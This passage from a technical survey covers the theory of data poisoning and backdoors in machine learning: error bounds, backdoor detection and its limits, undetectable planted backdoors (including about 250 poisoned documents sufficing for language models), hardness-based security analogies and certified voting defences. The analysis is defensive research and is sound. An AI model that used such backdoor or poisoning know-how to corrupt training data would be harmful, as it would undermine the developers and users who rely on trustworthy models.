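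Suppose that one sender accounts for a share p of all emails, and that nothing else reveals whether this sender's emails are spam. The emails are legitimate, but the attacker replaces a share η of the training examples with emails from this sender labelled "spam". The correct label then appears on a share (1 − η)p of the training examples and the false label on a share η. If p = η/(1 − η), these shares are equal, and the data would look the same if the emails were spam and the attacker labelled them as legitimate. No learner can then do better than guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of p. A learner can therefore guarantee an error rate below ε only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% for an error rate of 5%.

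Limited computation can make learning much harder. Johnson and Preparata's result, described in the third section, is that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard when some labels are wrong. Guruswami and Raghavendra later proved a much stronger version. Even if some half-space (the region on one side of a linear boundary) fits 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find one that fits 51%, only slightly more than the half that always predicting the more common label is guaranteed to fit.

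These results concern worst-case data and learners that must return a linear classifier. Blum and Saless note that Balcan and colleagues (2022) give an efficient learner that certifies the predictions of linear classifiers when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution.

For some problems, limited computation increases the error by only a small factor. Suppose a learner has to estimate the mean of normally distributed data in many dimensions, and a share η of the points is false. With unlimited computation, the error can be proportional to η. Known fast methods have an error proportional to η√ln(1/η). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) proved that no polynomial-time method can do substantially better if it uses the data only to estimate averages, as many standard algorithms do. For η = 1%, the extra factor is about 2.1, ignoring constants.

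With evasion too, a robust classifier may exist that no fast learner can find. Marro and Lombardi describe how Degwekar and colleagues (2019) extended results of Bubeck and colleagues (2018) that were based on cryptographic pseudo-random generators. For certain artificial tasks, learning a classifier that is 99% accurate under attack is as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, each example is a random string of bits, labelled by whether a secret selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. Marro and Lombardi call the problem NP-hard, but this is known only for its worst-case form. For random examples, its hardness is a cryptographic assumption.

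### Poisoning aimed at one prediction

An attacker who knows the test input can do more damage with the same budget. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* determines how much damage is possible in terms of the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If one of the classifiers is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where η is the share of examples the attacker can change. If none is perfect, the extra error compared with the best classifier is proportional to √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.01%, dη is 0.1% and √(dη) is about 3.2%.

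A coin-flipping example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a learner sees many flips of a coin and predicts one more, but an attacker can change 1% of the flips it sees. A good learner should mostly predict tails if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and mostly heads if it lands heads 60% of the time. If the learner's chance of predicting heads rises from 10% to 90% over this range, it must rise by at least 8 percentage points within some 2-point interval. For a coin in the middle of that interval, the attacker can shift the apparent share of heads by 1 point in whichever direction makes a wrong prediction more likely.

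When no classifier is perfect, the learner has to make random choices to reach this rate. An attacker can push a deterministic learner's error close to 100% by changing about √n of the n examples, the same scale as the √m replacements in the previous section. The paper's learner draws a classifier at random and favours those with fewer training errors, so changing a few examples only slightly alters the odds of drawing each classifier. A version of this learner keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance.

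These rates do not account for computation. The direct way to make the random draw is to calculate the training error of every classifier, but linear classifiers with ten features can label 1,000 examples in up to about 5 × 10²³ ways. The theorem therefore establishes what some learner can achieve, but it does not show whether a fast learner can achieve the same.

### Filtering out a backdoor

Many defences against backdoors try to remove the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask whether a learner could resist backdoors without this step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, filtering the data well enough and learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger are nearly equivalent statistically. With enough data, a method for either task gives a method for the other.

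The computational equivalence depends on minimising the robust loss, which counts a training example as an error if any allowed trigger would make the classifier mislabel it. Manoj and Blum point out that minimising this loss is feasible for linear classifiers when the triggers are small changes drawn from a suitable convex set. For neural networks, it poses the same problem as robust training, but with many inputs instead of one. A defence against poisoning can therefore be as hard to compute as a defence against evasion.

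A learner that can minimise the robust loss can also detect backdoors. Suppose an attacker adds a special character to spam emails and labels them as legitimate. A robust classifier has to label spam as spam with or without that character, so it contradicts the labels on the poisoned examples. If no classifier has a low robust loss, the learner rejects the data set. In Manoj and Blum's experiments on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

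This requires the defender to know which triggers are possible and to have enough clean data. However, adding clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Manoj and Blum show that if the learner has spare capacity to memorise inputs unlike the real data, an attacker can plant a backdoor with a number of poisoned examples that does not depend on the size of the clean set. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 documents were enough for language models of very different sizes, although the theorem covers a simpler kind of learner. If the learner has no spare capacity, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed.

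### Detecting poisoned data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* claims that a polynomial-time test can detect any effective attack on a data set, even if the attacker has unlimited computation. The test compares a clean reference set with a suspect set. For a given input, it uses each set to calculate a p-value for every label. The p-value measures how well the label fits that set. If no label fits both sets, the test reports poisoning.

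Suppose the input is a picture of a military jet with a trigger. With the clean set, the label "military jet" has a p-value of 0.6 and "airliner" has 0.02. With the suspect set, the values are 0.03 and 0.7. The smaller values for the two labels are 0.03 and 0.02, both below a threshold of 0.05, so the test reports poisoning. If both sets were independent clean samples, the test would wrongly report poisoning for at most 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of inputs.

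The guarantee is narrower than the claim suggests. It assumes that the defender has clean reference data whose order carries no information, and it covers attackers who alter existing examples but not those who add new ones. It also counts an attack as effective only if, by the test's own p-values, the attacker's label is the only one that fits the suspect set and does not fit the clean set. This definition requires the two sets to disagree, so the theorem does not cover an attack that fools the victim's model without producing these p-values. In experiments with visible patches, the test's miss rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10, but 1.2 points higher on a set of traffic signs.

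Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no method can detect backdoors without explicit or implicit knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few different values. This limit is statistical, so faster computers would not remove it, but it doesn't rule out detection in specific settings.

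Defenders also face a computational limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors planted by whoever trains the model. This does not contradict the claim about poisoned data sets, since an attacker who controls the training can leave the data clean. If the argument from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* in the previous section is right, an attacker who can only poison the data cannot get the same protection from detection.

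## Whether a hardness proof gives security

Proving that an evasion or poisoning attack is NP-hard doesn't show that a model is secure against it. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but many instances may still be easy. Cryptography does protect people by relying on attackers' limited computing power. However, it needs problems that are hard on average, and the proofs for evasion and poisoning only establish hardness in the worst case.

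### The case for relying on hardness

Garg and colleagues point out that an attacker with unlimited computation can break any encryption method that uses a short key for a much longer message, by trying every key. A 128-bit key still protects the message in practice, because a computer that tried 10¹⁵ keys a second would need about 10¹⁶ years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

By the same standard, a defence against poisoning only has to stop attacks that someone could carry out in practice. Requiring more can limit what the defence guarantees. Garg and colleagues note that robustness certificates assume an attacker with unlimited computation, and that the certified distances are too small to rule out every change a person would overlook. They suggest that certificates against attackers with limited computation might guarantee more, and their signature-based task is an artificial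 case where such attackers fail but unlimited ones succeed.

Poisoning looks like a good candidate for security based on computational hardness. The NP-hardness proofs hold in the white-box setting, so the problem stays hard even if the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. Checking one poisoned data set can take a full training run, and an attacker who releases poisoned data may not get a second try.

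### What a guarantee needs

A cryptosystem must be hard to break for almost every key its users generate, and its designers decide how users generate them. Nobody has similar control over training data. The hardness proofs for poisoning use data sets built from networks of points, which ordinary emails or photographs may not resemble. The square-root attacks in the sixth section run in polynomial time on randomly drawn examples. Soltanalian's result on noisy ReLU networks brings evasion closer to average-case hardness, but neither the evasion nor the poisoning proofs show that the instances attackers usually meet are hard.

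The attack must also be hard for someone who will accept less than the optimum. A poisoning attacker can often partly succeed, unlike someone attacking an ideal cipher, which reveals nothing about the message. Even on the data sets in the label-flipping proof, an attacker can always succeed with at most twice the minimum number of flips by using the simple approximation method for vertex cover and flipping the labels of the chosen points. Even approximate evasion attacks are hard on some networks, but the most extreme examples don't work for images with 256 brightness levels.

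NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard at any particular size. There are about 166 million ways to flip three of 1,000 labels. If training takes a millisecond, an attacker can try them all in 46 hours. The same search is infeasible against a large language model because each training run takes so much computation, which would be true even if poisoning were not NP-hard.

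A guarantee must also cover every power the attacker may have, because the attacker will choose the easiest attack. The third section's hardness proof for deletions from the land survey helps only if nobody can add records, since one unrestricted insertion achieves the same result.

Cryptographers can also make attacks harder by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the time an exhaustive search takes and barely slows down the user. The poisoning proofs assume that the number of features or examples grows, but they don't show that increasing either makes typical attacks harder. For nearest neighbours, more features can help the attacker, as they did in Vartanian and colleagues' experiments on random data.

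### A cryptosystem modelled on an NP-hard problem

In 1978, Merkle and Hellman proposed a cryptosystem based on the knapsack problem, here in the form of deciding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. As Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, explains, the receiver starts with a list for which the problem is easy, because each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, and then disguises it. A tiny version works like this:

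1. The receiver picks the secret numbers 2, 3, 7 and 14, a multiplier of 12 and a modulus of 31.
2. She multiplies each secret number by 12 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. This gives the public numbers 24, 5, 22 and 13.
3. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits the total, 59.
4. The receiver multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and gets a remainder of 23. Subtracting the largest secret number that fits each time gives 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, which reveals the bits.

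An eavesdropper knows only the public numbers and the total, and so seems to face a general knapsack problem. With 100 numbers, the best general method took around 2⁵⁰ steps. The system could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA, a cryptosystem based on factoring.

In December 1978, Shamir and Zippel's *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* broke a simplified version of the scheme but reported that the full system seemed to resist the attack. In spring 1982, Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack on the full basic system.

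Shamir's attack exploits a pattern left by the disguise. Multiplying the public numbers by 13 gives 312, 65, 286 and 169, which are slightly more than 10, 2, 9 and 5 times 31. The fractions 10/24, 2/5, 9/22 and 5/13 therefore all lie just below 13/31. With numbers of realistic size, such fractions are so close together that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and an attacker can find them in polynomial time by solving an integer program with only a few unknowns.

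The attacker doesn't need to recover the receiver's secrets. In the example, a multiplier of 21 and a modulus of 50 turn the public numbers into 4, 5, 12 and 23, another easy list. They turn the transmitted 59 into 39, which is 4 + 12 + 23, so the attacker reads the same bits as the receiver.

Lenstra's *Integer Programming and Cryptography* corrects a press report that Shamir had solved the general knapsack problem. That problem is still NP-complete, but Merkle and Hellman's cryptosystem used only special instances of it. Poisoning attackers can similarly avoid the hard problem. Cinà and colleagues did so with a heuristic that never solves the bilevel program.

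Using longer lists did not make the system secure. Lagarias analysed a variant of Shamir's attack and showed that, for a fixed ratio of message length to transmitted length, the share of systems it fails to break is at most a constant divided by the number of items on the list. Researchers later broke versions with several layers of disguise, and they found fast methods for many knapsack problems with very large numbers, disguised or not. Some attacks on related systems, including those in Odlyzko's *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (1984), had no rigorous proof of success, but an attacker doesn't need one if the attack works.

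In theory, too, NP-hardness is a poor fit for encryption. Odlyzko describes a result by Brassard that, roughly, breaking a cryptosystem cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP. A transmitted total has only one correct decryption, so the message is a short proof of the answer to a question such as "Is the first bit 1?", whether that answer is yes or no. If NP and coNP differ, optimal label flipping is therefore harder in the worst case than breaking such a cipher, yet its hardness offers less security.

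### Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

A voter manipulates an election by misreporting preferences to get a better result. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can be manipulated. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested choosing a rule under which a successful manipulation exists but is hard to find.

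Many common voting rules are computationally easy to manipulate. A manipulator puts their favourite candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, for a large class of rules, this method finds a vote that makes the favourite win if there is one.

They also found that this method fails for a voting rule called second-order Copeland. The rule ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win and breaks ties, much as chess tournaments do, by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten. Helping one candidate can therefore also help everyone who beat that candidate.

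The hardness proof represents each clause of a logical formula as a rival candidate who trails the favourite by three tie-break points. Each rival has beaten three candidates, one for each literal (a variable or its negation) in the clause. For every variable, the manipulator's vote decides the contest between "p" and "not p", and the loser counts as true. A rival catches up only if all three candidates it has beaten win these contests, which makes every literal in its clause false. The favourite therefore wins alone exactly when every clause contains a true literal.

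Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this result. They would have preferred a rule that was dependably hard to manipulate, as in cryptography, and said that good heuristics would weaken the practical value of their idea. They also noted that real elections might be small enough to search exhaustively. With five candidates, a voter can try all 120 rankings.

Later work confirmed many of these concerns. The 2010 survey *AI's War on Manipulation*, by Faliszewski and Procaccia, describes a greedy method for manipulating elections under the Borda rule, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. If some number of manipulators could succeed, the method finds a successful plan that needs at most one more manipulator.

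Under many voting rules, when the other votes vary fairly independently, a coalition of manipulators nearly always succeeds if it is much larger than the square root of the number of other voters, and nearly always fails if it is much smaller. With 10,000 other voters, the difficult cases are coalitions of around 100. Other researchers proved that when all rankings are equally likely, even a randomly chosen false ranking succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship.

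Supporters of the idea have several replies. Bartholdi and colleagues argue that worst-case hardness is a fitting response to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem is itself a worst-case result and doesn't show how often elections are manipulable. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that real votes are far from random and regard the question as unsettled. Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, argues for using experiments to find the difficult cases. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, still hold that complexity may be the key to defending elections.

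The reply about worst-case threats is weaker for poisoning, because Xu et al. and Souly et al. have already carried out successful attacks on ordinary data. Hardness that hinders only some attackers may still be useful, since those attackers must use more resources or accept a weaker attack. But a defender who wants a guarantee needs to know how often finding an attack is hard.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

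Some defences work however much computation the attacker has. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Inserting or deleting an example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose that 250 models classify a photograph, with 150 votes for "dog", 90 for "cat" and ten for other labels. Each insertion or deletion in the training set can move at most one vote from "dog" to "cat", which reduces the lead of 60 by two. Thirty such changes can at worst produce a tie at 120 votes each. The method gives ties to the label that comes first on a fixed list, so the prediction is safe against 30 changes if "dog" comes before "cat" and against 29 if it doesn't.

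Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered example may end up in a different part. The certificate therefore covers 15 altered examples, or 14 if "cat" wins ties. If an example's part depends only on its image, flipping the label affects just one model, so the certificate covers 30 flips.

The method must assign each example to a part using only that example's contents. If it assigned examples by their position in a list, one insertion at the top could move every later example into a different part and change all 250 models. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. For images, this can be as simple as summing the pixel values. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same model.

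The defender can compute the certificate from the poisoned data, because the budget treats insertions and deletions alike. The certificate also covers backdoors in a limited sense, because it guarantees that an input with a trigger gets the label the models would have given it if they had been trained on clean data.

This guarantee doesn't rely on any problem being hard. It assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every model whose data change, so the worst attack can be calculated with one subtraction. The hardness proof for bagging in the third section requires training samples that overlap. Keeping the parts separate removes that difficulty for both the defender and the attacker.

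The problem becomes hard again if the defender wants an exact guarantee for a whole test set. Suppose five models classify three images, and each image gets the correct label by three votes to two. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about the first image, models 1, 4 and 5 about the second, and models 2, 3 and 4 about the third. One insertion could change any one of the three predictions, so no image can be certified on its own. But no model is right about all three images, so a single insertion can change at most two predictions. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* computes guarantees like this for small groups of test inputs and adds them up, which gives a lower bound on the number of safe predictions in time proportional to the size of the test set.

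### What the guarantee costs

With k models, a certificate can never cover more than k/2 changes. Using more models raises this limit but leaves less data for each one. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images were guaranteed to keep a correct label:

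| Data set | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without poisoning | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, so adding models helps the defender only up to a point. Nine changes are 0.018% of the 50,000 training images, while the gradient-matching attack in the fifth section altered 500.

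Training takes little extra computation because each model trains on only a small part of the data. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Classifying an input, however, requires running every model.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can only flip labels, because all the models can then share features learned from all the images without using their labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, sharing features raised the average accuracy of a single model from 23% to 76%. The vote was 89% accurate, and the certificate covered 392 flips for half of the test images.

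*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that large improvements in defence will have to come from learners that need less data. It conjectures that if accurate predictions need at least n examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 1,000, the limit is about 50. A vote among 50 models, each trained on a separate 1,000 examples, can tolerate at most 25. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and so is the extension of voting in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022).

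Sosnin and colleagues' exact certificates from 2026 apply to a single ordinary model without splitting the data, but so far they work only for small linear models.

Applying the voting method to a large language model would be difficult. Protecting against the roughly 250 documents that Souly and colleagues inserted would require at least 500 models. If the 260 billion training tokens of their largest model were divided equally, each model would get 520 million tokens, or one for every 25 parameters if it kept the original 13 billion parameters. Every query would also have to run on all 500 models.

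### What hardness proofs are good for

NP-hardness proofs help researchers decide which tools are worth building. If P and NP differ, no exact solver will be fast on every instance. With 100 labels, even a computer 1,000 times faster could extend an exhaustive search only from four label flips to six. A developer who needs a guarantee for a large data set will usually do better with a looser bound or a different learner.

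The proofs also help identify easier problems, because each one depends on conditions that a designer may be able to remove. Voting among models trained on separate data removes the overlap between training samples, and limiting a linear classifier to a few features removes another such condition.

An NP-hardness proof is also a reason not to treat failed attacks as evidence of security, because a search can easily miss an optimal attack that is hard to compute. Shamir and Zippel's method did not break the full Merkle–Hellman system in 1978, but Shamir broke it less than four years later. A failed search is stronger evidence of security against evasion on small networks, where comparisons with exact solvers show that heuristics come close to the optimum. Nobody has made the same comparison for poisoning large neural networks, so an auditor who tries every known attack without success has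 shown only that those attacks fail.
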